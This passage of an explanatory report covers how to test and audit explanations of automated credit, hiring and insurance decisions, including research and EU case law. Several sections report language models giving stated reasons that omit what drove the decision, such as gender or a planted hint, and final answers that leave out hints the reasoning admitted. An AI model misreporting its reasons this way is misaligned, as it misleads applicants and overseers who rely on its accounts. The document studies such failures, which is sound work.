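A lender can combine these ideas into a test that an explanation method must pass before it is used. The lender first defines when an explanation counts as right, for example when it predicts the model's decision for at least 95 per cent of 1,000 fresh inputs near the applicant. How strict the standard should be depends on the decision. The lender then draws refused applicants at random, checks each explanation and counts the failures.

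If a method is right with probability *p*, the chance that *n* random cases all pass is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 90, this is just under 1 per cent. If all 90 cases pass, the lender can therefore be 99 per cent confident that the method is right for at least 95 per cent of such applicants. The test takes 90,000 queries, or a minute and a half at a thousand queries a second.

| Claim, at 99 per cent confidence | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed if one failure is acceptable |
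|---|---|---|
| Right at least 95% of the time | 90 | 130 |
| Right at least 99% of the time | 459 | 662 |

Good methods often fail the strictest version of the test. A method that is right 99 per cent of the time has only a 40 per cent chance of being right 90 times in a row, but a 63 per cent chance of at most one failure in 130. The lender has to choose the version in advance and cannot keep drawing new samples until one passes, because a method that is right only 95 per cent of the time has about a 10 per cent chance of passing within ten attempts. The applicants also have to be new to the method, because results on cases the lender used to adjust the method's settings will be too favourable.

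Passing the test does not guarantee that any one applicant's explanation is correct. The 95 per cent figure applies to the population as a whole, and the errors may all fall on the same kind of person. Suppose the method is wrong for every self-employed applicant, and they make up 1 per cent of refusals. A sample of 90 refusals has a 40 per cent chance of including none of them, so the method could pass and still give every self-employed applicant a wrong explanation.

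Testing 90 self-employed applicants separately would reveal this, but the lender has to think of testing that group, and errors could be concentrated in a smaller group within it. For one applicant, it is better to check that applicant's letter where possible. If the letter gives a counterfactual, the check takes one query.

### Auditors who see only decisions and explanations

So far the firm has been testing its own explanations, and an applicant or regulator may not trust it to do this. *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations are unreliable when the party supplying them and the party receiving them have conflicting interests. Different methods can give different explanations of the same decision, often there is no accepted way to determine which is right, and the supplier chooses among them.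 *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reports research in which SHAP and LIME explanations made discriminatory models look fair.

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether an outside auditor could catch inaccurate explanations. The auditor might be a regulator or a group of applicants who pool their letters. The auditor receives a random set of cases with the model's decision and explanation for each, but can't query the model.

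Each explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model within it. The explanation's local loss is the share of the population in that region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor picks a threshold *γ*, such as 10 per cent, and tries to estimate what share of explanations have a local loss of at least *γ*.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other people who fall within its region. By the formula for sampled guarantees, 738 of them are enough to estimate the local loss to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The auditor can expect to find that many among 73,800 applicants if the region covers 1 per cent of the population, but would need 738 million applicants if it covers one person in a million.

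Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define locality, *λ*, as the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses. An auditor might hope to get around a small *λ* by combining rough estimates from many regions, but they prove that this can't work in general. Let *ε* be the auditor's tolerance, both for the threshold and for the estimated share. For any auditing procedure, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases is at most

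1 / (2592 *λ*<sup>1 − 8*ε*</sup>).

They also give a procedure that works for every model. It divides the cases into two groups and uses one group to check the explanations given to the other. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs at most about

1/*ε*² + 1/(*λγ*²*ε*²)

cases. Both bounds grow almost in proportion to 1/*λ*, so locality largely determines how difficult the audit is.

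When a model has many inputs, the region an explanation applies to can contain an extremely small share of the population. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a population that lies on three nested spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in another. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3<sup>1−*d*</sup> of the population, where *d* is the number of inputs.

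With 20 inputs, that is one case in 1.2 billion. For a locality that small and *ε* = 0.01, 84,000 cases can be too few by the first formula. With 30 inputs, two billion can be too few. The second formula guarantees success only after about 10¹⁵ cases for 20 inputs and *γ* = 0.1. The number of cases actually needed could be anywhere between the two formulas' results, but even the lower figures may be more than a group of applicants could collect.

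The lower bound concerns the worst case, and the spheres are an artificial example. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors, which looks for rules that cover many people, can give auditable explanations for tabular data with few inputs. SHAP falls outside their framework because its scores don't specify a region or a rule. A successful audit shows only that the rules match the model, and rules that match it can still mislead in other ways.

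### Auditors who can choose their queries

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) reaches more hopeful results for a different kind of audit. The auditor chooses inputs and receives a decision and an explanation for each, to find out whether the model ever uses a particular feature, such as an applicant's sex. The auditor knows the type of model and, at first, trusts the explanations.

For a linear model with numerical inputs, one counterfactual explanation is enough to show which inputs the model uses. The nearest counterfactual is the smallest change to an applicant's inputs that reverses the decision, and it changes each input in proportion to its weight. If it leaves the postcode unchanged, the postcode has a weight of zero and the model never uses it.

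For a decision tree, the explanation is the path that leads to the decision. In the worst case, the auditor may need about as many queries as the tree has nodes (branching points and leaves). Yadav and colleagues ran each audit 1,000 times and found that the average number of queries was much lower.

| Data set and depth of tree | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
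|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Anchors gave a similar result for linear models. They don't help in the worst case, but with typical anchors on the income data, the auditor reached a lower error with less than half as many queries.

These results are compatible with Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's because Yadav and colleagues use truthful explanations to learn about a model, while Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg test whether the explanations are accurate. If the auditor has to check the explanations, much of the reduction in queries is lost. Checking the stated precision of one anchor to within one percentage point takes about 26,500 queries for 99 per cent confidence. If changing an applicant's sex alters at least 1 per cent of decisions, 459 random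 pairs that differ only in sex are enough to detect this with the same confidence. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the anchors if the supplier is likely to be dishonest.

### Ways to hold the supplier to its explanations

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an independent auditor needs more access to the model. Even permission to query it would help a great deal, because the auditor could create cases inside an explanation's region instead of waiting for applicants to fall within it. If the auditor can generate realistic cases there, checking 90 explanations with 738 queries each takes about 66,000 queries, however small the regions are. Suppliers may resist giving further access if the model is valuable intellectual property.

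An auditor can't tell from queries whether the model being tested is the one that makes the decisions. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the supplier give its model to a trusted third party, which would answer the auditor's questions. The third party would also have to confirm that it has the model in use, for instance by comparing the model's outputs with a sample of past decisions.

Another safeguard is to fix the explanation method before the audit begins, as Yadav and colleagues assume. The agreement must also specify the baseline, the number of samples and the random seed to leave the supplier little choice. This would make explanations repeatable, but they would all have the weaknesses of the chosen method.

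Cryptography could enforce such an agreement without revealing the model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. The supplier would first publish a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the model but keeps it secret. Each letter would then come with a proof that the committed model made the decision and that the agreed method, run on that model, produced the explanation. Yadav and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs as a way to protect a supplier's confidentiality during an audit. Creating these proofs takes far more computation than running the model.

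Such a proof would show even an applicant who distrusts the supplier that it followed the agreed procedure, but not that the procedure gives a useful explanation. For example, a correctly calculated Shapley value for applicant 1's debt would still be misleading.

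## Decisions made by large language models

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. It works differently from a credit model, which takes a fixed list of inputs and normally returns the same output for the same inputs. Employers use large language models to screen job applications, and insurers can use them to help assess claims. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that international guidance for insurance supervisors treats explaining claims decisions as especially important, although United States bank guidance on models excludes generative AI.

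An application or a claim is free text, so it has no fixed list of inputs. A sufficient reason would have to guarantee the decision whatever else the text might say, so even a firm that owns the model is unlikely to be able to explain a decision exactly. The model also calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random using these probabilities, so the same application can get different decisions. If someone asks the model why it refused an application, its answer will be fluent whether or not it is true.

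### Repeating the run

Before testing what affects a decision, an analyst needs to know how much the decision varies when the inputs stay the same. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored 572 CVs seven times each, using the same instructions and job descriptions. They averaged each CV's scores to find the top five for each job, then counted how many of those five dropped out in a typical run. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 18 per cent dropped out, and with GPT-6 Luna, 30 per cent did.

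They also added a name or a statement of gender, ethnicity or origin to each CV. With GPT-6 Luna, between 25 and 50 per cent of the original top five then dropped out, compared with 30 per cent when the unchanged CVs were rerun. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the edits moved fewer candidates than the reruns did, partly because a rerun gave every candidate a new score, while an edit changed only one candidate's score. The edits had no statistically significant effect on either model's average scores or ranks, but so much random variation could hide a real effect.

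Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. Only 3 per cent of its top five changed between runs, so the researchers could detect demographic effects as small as 0.1 points on a 100-point scale.

A firm that uses an ordinary language model can reduce the randomness by running the model on each application many times and taking the majority decision. If the model invites an applicant to interview in 60 per cent of runs, the majority decision from 101 runs will be to invite them about 98 per cent of the time.

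### Changing one fact

The text version of a one-at-a-time sensitivity test compares rates instead of single outputs. The analyst rewrites one fact, leaves the rest of the application alone, runs both versions many times and compares how often each succeeds. If the rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> after *n* runs of each version, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about

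1.96 × √( [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / *n* ).

Suppose a rejected applicant's CV has a two-year employment gap, and the analyst fills it with a job like the earlier ones.

| Runs of each version | Invited with the gap | Invited without the gap | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 15 | 15 points | ±29 points |
| 200 | 120 | 150 | 15 points | ±9 points |

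The first row is no evidence that the gap matters, because two batches of 20 runs on the same CV would differ by at least 15 points about 40 per cent of the time. The second row shows a real effect of between 6 and 24 points. Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. The analyst needs nearly 1,500 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 65 per cent.

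Changing only one fact is harder in prose than in a table. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different genders and ethnic groups. Five older language models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent.

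However, the versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. The men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". In a further test on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations they tested, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap.

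Even a neutral rewording can change a language model's output. An analyst who tests the effect of removing an employment gap from an application should therefore also test a version that describes the gap in different words. If rewording "two years out of work" changes the invitation rate as much as removing the gap does, the analyst has found sensitivity to phrasing.

A model's treatment of one candidate can differ from its average. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated $899 more on average for the male versions of résumés, but for a single résumé the difference could favor either version. An applicant who wants to know how the model treats their résumé needs repeated runs on it. Anyone with access to the same version of the model can check the result by running the test again.

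### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model to explain its decision takes much less work than a sensitivity analysis, but the explanation can omit a factor that influenced the decision. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs, and its explanations cited age, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. None of its explanations in either version mentioned gender.

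Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. A second language model lists the facts in a question and rewrites the question with each fact changed or removed. The effect of a fact is the average, over its alternative values, of

*D*( answers after the change ‖ answers before ),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. In the employment-gap example, moving from 60 to 75 per cent gives 0.05. The researchers also record how often the explanations imply that each fact mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two lists of numbers, so 1 means that the explanations cite facts in proportion to their effects.

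On questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical questions the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. Each set had 30 questions, so the margins of error are too wide to rank the models. For GPT-3.5 on the social bias questions, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.42 to 1.

A single score can also hide the most important omission. In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited the patient's vital signs, which had less than a quarter as much effect.

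Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a more practical test, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions. They gave 18 language models descriptions of people, such as patients or employees, and asked for a prediction and an explanation. Other models then predicted what each would answer about a similar person, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

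(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the explanation has removed a third of the errors and scores 0.33. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations carried information. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

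Some of these errors come from randomness, since nobody can reliably predict a model that gives inconsistent answers. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers calculated that a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would score only 0.78. The model's explanations scored 0.36, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

A model might explain its own behaviour better than another model can. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that explanations from a different family of models scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower than a model's own. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on the same evidence about one of them, and the other model predicted that model's behaviour just as well as it did itself. The experiments differ enough that both results could be true, but any advantage seems small. A model's stated reason for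 refusing an applicant is therefore a hypothesis, and the fact that the model itself gave it does not make it more authoritative.

### Asking the model what would have changed its decision

A counterfactual from the model is easier to check because it makes a definite prediction. If a model writes that it would have approved a claim with a police report attached, the insurer can add the report and run the claim again. The new run has to be in a separate conversation, or the earlier answer may influence it.

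In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models' counterfactual explanations of their own decisions. The tasks had only two to four inputs, so the researchers could query every combination and find the smallest change that altered a model's decision. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, the suggested change nearly always worked but was usually far larger than necessary. Asked how a house would have to differ to be worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the data 46 per cent of the time, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

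When asked for the smallest change that would alter their decision, the models usually changed too little. In predicting income, the share of counterfactuals that altered the decision fell from 97 to 36 per cent. No model found the nearest counterfactual more than 32 per cent of the time on any task. Most failures weren't due to chance. For one model, 91 per cent of the failed counterfactuals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

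Larger models may be better at producing counterfactual explanations of their own decisions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. Each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to name its key reasons before editing made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked as relevant, but the edits changed the classification less often. A firm that judges explanations by how sensible they look could therefore choose the less accurate method.

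### Reading the written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may omit something that influenced the answer. To test for such omissions, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion that a particular wrong answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 measurements by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

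Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, most current in early 2026. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. According to one automated judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 83 per cent. The table shows six of the models, and its last two columns come from a simpler keyword search.

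| Model | Hint acknowledged, first judge | Hint acknowledged, second method | Keywords in the reasoning | Keywords in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
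| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39 to 75 per cent doesn't show that written reasoning has become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was different and the model may have been updated. Acknowledgement rates also varied with the type of hint. They were 35.5 per cent for a hint that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation and 79 per cent for a hint that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

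The final answer, which is usually all an applicant sees, often left out the hint even when the reasoning mentioned it. Young interprets this as suppression, but a model that gives very short answers would also leave it out.

A model can also mention a planted hint more easily than an influence spread across a whole CV. In the hiring tests in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), interview rates differed between demographic groups, but a keyword search and an automated review found no justifications that mentioned race or gender. A model's written reasoning can suggest which facts to test, but a fact may have influenced the decision even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

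### Tracing the computation

An attribution graph is an attempt to show what happened inside the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) build one by replacing some of the model's layers with a simpler component trained to imitate them. The component represents its calculations as "features", only a few of which are active for any given text. Researchers label a feature, for example as "employment gap", after looking at the texts that activate it. The graph shows how strongly each input word and active feature contributed to other features and to the next piece of output.

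The imitation is imperfect, so the graph contains error nodes. If a layer's real output is 1.0 and the features account for 0.7, an error node carries the other 0.3. This makes the graph's total correct for that text, but nobody can tell what the 0.3 represents. Without these corrections, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next piece of text as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. In a companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

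The first graphs also didn't show why the model drew on some words and not others. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover this. Each graph also explains only one small piece of output, which is a difficulty when a hiring or claims decision follows pages of written reasoning.

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about a single decision, but researchers can test parts of it. The software package *circuit-tracer* lets them set a feature to a chosen value and see how the output changes. If switching off the feature labelled "employment gap" turns a refusal into an invitation, that feature affected the decision, although its label could still be wrong.

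Other tools for reading a model's internal state have done poorly on everyday behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong language model three such tools and asked it to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change another model's response. It did no better than with the conversation text alone. The tools' output usually included both the edited fact and the behaviour, but one tool's output identified the fact as the cause in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where it was.

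### Models built to be interpretable

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built the explanation into the model instead. They compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with them, and trained a model called Steerling-8B to use them. Just before it produces each token, its internal state *h* passes through a layer that splits it into named concepts *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on, plus an unnamed remainder *u*. The score for a possible next token *y* is then

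*h* · *W*<sub>*y*</sub> = *c*<sub>1</sub> · *W*<sub>*y*</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> · *W*<sub>*y*</sub> + … + *u* · *W*<sub>*y*</sub>,

where *W*<sub>*y*</sub> is a fixed list of weights for that token. If the score for "refuse" were 4, for example, a concept for gaps in employment might supply 2.5 of it, other concepts 0.5 and the remainder 1.

This sum is exact, so an analyst can check what it states about a single output, and can also reduce a concept's strength and see how the output changes. But the sum covers only the last step. The rest of the network, which determines how strongly each concept applies to an applicant's CV, is as hard to explain as any other network. The sum also includes a remainder that has no label, and a concept's label may not match what the model uses the concept for.

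Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models. This difference does not isolate the effect of interpretability, because the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In controlled comparisons, Madsen and colleagues found a small drop in performance that stayed constant across a thousandfold range of computing power. The concept layer makes up 4 per cent of the model's parameters, and they expect that share to fall below 1 per cent in the largest models. Steerling-8B is far smaller than those models, so the claim that the drop would stay small at their size is still a forecast.

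### Testing a suggested reason

An analyst can edit the prompt to test a reason suggested by the model's explanation, its written reasoning or a graph. A program by Karvonen and colleagues automates this. It finds an unexpected response, proposes causes, and tests them with 5 to 15 edits, running each edited prompt 30 times. Google's Gemma 3, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A full investigation costs about $1 to $2, which a firm could afford for a disputed refusal, though perhaps not for every refusal letter.

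The effects in a hiring case may be much smaller than that. If the model gives the employment gap as its reason for a rejection, the 200 runs of each version in the earlier example support the claim that filling the gap raises this applicant's chance of an interview from about 60 to about 75 per cent. This doesn't justify telling the applicant "we would have invited you if you had no gap", because the model still turns down the edited CV in a quarter of runs.

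## What courts and supervisors accept today

An accurate explanation must also give the information that the law requires. European Union and United States rules differ on who receives an explanation and what it must tell them. None of the rules below sets a numerical standard for accuracy, such as the share of explanations that must be right, but some require the explanation to match what the firm actually did.

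| Rule | Who receives the explanation | Question to answer | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 15(1)(h) | person affected by an automated decision | Which of my data did the firm use, and how? | the procedure "actually applied"; no figure |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | credit applicant | How did the lender assess me, and how did automated processing affect the decision? | clear and comprehensible; no figure |
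| EU AI Act, Article 86 | person affected by a high-risk system | What part did the system play, and what were the main elements of the decision? | clear and meaningful; no figure |
| US Regulation B | refused credit applicant | What were the principal reasons? | must accurately describe the factors considered; no figure |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | the bank's own validators and managers | Does the model work as expected, and what are its limits? | none for explanations |
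| Insurance supervisors' 2025 paper | customers, insurers' staff and supervisors | How did the system reach this outcome? | no figure |

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused to let a customer, known in court papers as CK, take out or extend a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found CK's finances too weak. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them is based solely on automated processing.

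The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK this information. The firm went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. By then it had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had given CK nothing further. CK sued again.

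This time a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included scores the firm had calculated in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the firm's account. The court had reason to want a check because the firm had given CK information suggesting that her credit was very good, yet the operator had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

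The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR requires, and the Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. They reasoned that the right exists to let people comment on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons for it. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

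The judges added that complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining. A lender can't refuse to explain a neural network's decision on the grounds that finding its smallest sufficient reason is computationally hard. But the judges didn't require an explanation that exact. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court describes the aim as letting people understand which of their data the firm used and how.

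### Telling people how different data would have changed the result

The Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Counterfactual explanations and changing one input at a time both fit that description. But the suggestion leaves the decision to the national court and concerns only whether the explanation is clear enough.

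The judges did not specify how many variations a firm should try, or whether it should combine them. No single change reverses the three-input lender's refusal of applicant 2, so a report on single changes would be truthful but would not show which facts counted. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that no procedure can produce a single counterfactual that is enough to contest a decision, and that applicants also need to know what kind of evidence to look for.

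The words "actually applied" come closest to an accuracy standard, because they exclude a plausible account of some other procedure. If the profile that led to CK's refusal differed from the result the firm had shown her, as the Vienna court believed, the firm had to explain the difference. But the judges did not consider how far an approximate explanation may depart from the model. LIME describes a simpler model fitted near the case, so a firm that relies on it could be challenged on whether it has described the procedure it applied. A counterfactual is safer if the firm has run it through its model, because it then shows what the model does with those inputs.

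### Who can check the explanation

CK did not win an automatic right to the comparison scores on the expert's list. A firm that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A lender that uses a vendor's closed model therefore can't refuse access just by saying the model is confidential.

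In *Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest automated decisions, because it excludes detailed technical information and puts them through a burdensome balancing procedure. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* objects that experts with access to the formula could explain it to consumers, or use it to audit the model and support a lawsuit.

That objection is strongest when the applicant hires the expert. The ruling does not prevent a firm from disclosing its formula, and the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work. An authority could therefore query the model and check a sample of explanations. An applicant's expert has no such power and may see only the decision and the explanation, which would make inaccurate explanations very hard to detect.

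### Credit agencies and general weights

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency may then have to provide the explanation, even though it only supplied the score and the lender made the final decision.

National courts have disagreed about what that explanation should contain. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that Amsterdam's Court of Appeal required only aggregate weights (how much each factor counts across all cases) and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, wanted both these weights and the reasons for the individual result.

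The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment supports including individual reasons, because the right it describes covers the result of the decision as well as how the mechanism works. Aggregate weights are the same for every applicant, so they can't supply those reasons. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden has since found that SCHUFA broke the law by not explaining the specific factors and weighting behind one consumer's score of 85.96 per cent.

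None of this gives people a right to recalculate their score. Górski reports that courts weighing trade secrets against access have generally let firms describe the categories of data and the main factors while withholding source code and exact parameters. A firm can give this description using a feature attribution or a few counterfactuals, provided they are true of the model.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

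Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive has given credit applicants in the EU more specific rights when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), applicants can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision.

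Górski points out that "involves" is a much lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely". If a lender's staff make every final decision without relying strongly on the score, the lender can avoid the GDPR right. The directive still covers the lender if software processed the applicant's data as part of the assessment.

The directive doesn't define "logic" or "effects". Górski notes that a lender could read the directive as requiring anything from a statement that it used an AI system to a set of mathematical formulae. But the reference to effects on the decision suggests that a general description of the model is not enough. For applicant 1, a lender could give two exact explanations: the automated assessment led to the refusal because of late payments, and the model would have approved the same application with a clean record.

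### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a similar right to people affected by decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

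An explanation under Article 86 must therefore describe both what the model did and how people used its output. Suppose an employer's software scores job applications and a manager reads only the top 20. A rejected applicant should learn that the score determined whether anyone read the application, which a SHAP chart of the score would not show.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including the provisions that define them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit. The proposal would not postpone Article 86, but because the article covers only high-risk systems, it would be doubtful whether anyone could use the right it grants before the definition applies.

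Credit applicants may not need Article 86, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right for credit scoring. Rejected job applicants have no equivalent directive, so the article matters more to them.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, translate the Act's duties into technical properties and score ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each, to help firms choose a method. They started with estimates from ChatGPT and revised all of them after checking the literature. SHAP scores 5 and LIME scores 2 on "no false positives", the property that an explanation includes only inputs that influence the output.

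SHAP's top mark is hard to reconcile with the score it gives to applicant 1's debt, which made no difference to the refusal. Sovrano and colleagues warn that their marks are not proof of compliance. A firm could use the marks to shortlist methods, but it would still have to test each one on its own model.

### Criticism of the European approach

Górski argues that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which firms comply formally but applicants learn nothing they can use. Developers designed most explanation methods for their own purposes, such as finding faults in a model. Górski cites studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of these methods.

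Górski's remedy is to also require a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the decision. Górski compares a bank that relies on a credit score to a judge who relies on an expert witness. The judge can't simply write that the expert decided the case, and the bank shouldn't be able to simply cite the score. Górski thinks technical explanations are often equivalent to a judge reporting which neurons fired, which nobody expects a judge to do.

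A justification is easier to contest than a list of weights, but it can be persuasive and false. The three-input lender could justify refusing applicant 1 by pointing to high debt. High debt is normally a good reason to refuse credit, but it made no difference in this case. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit their errors. Using them would make the problem of false justifications worse unless the lender tested each stated reason on the model that made the decision. The duty to describe the procedure "actually applied" supports such a test.

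SmarterArticles reports that a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law and computer science fails to do so. This is a serious problem for firms, because the judgments and directives leave the choice of method to them, and the research that should guide that choice is weak.

In *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring*, Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) point out that the rules don't settle which explanation is sufficient, how to verify its fidelity, or how to stop a firm from picking the most convenient of several plausible explanations. They propose an intermediary that would describe the behaviour of confidential models in standard disclosures for consumers and supervisors.

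### Principal reasons in the United States

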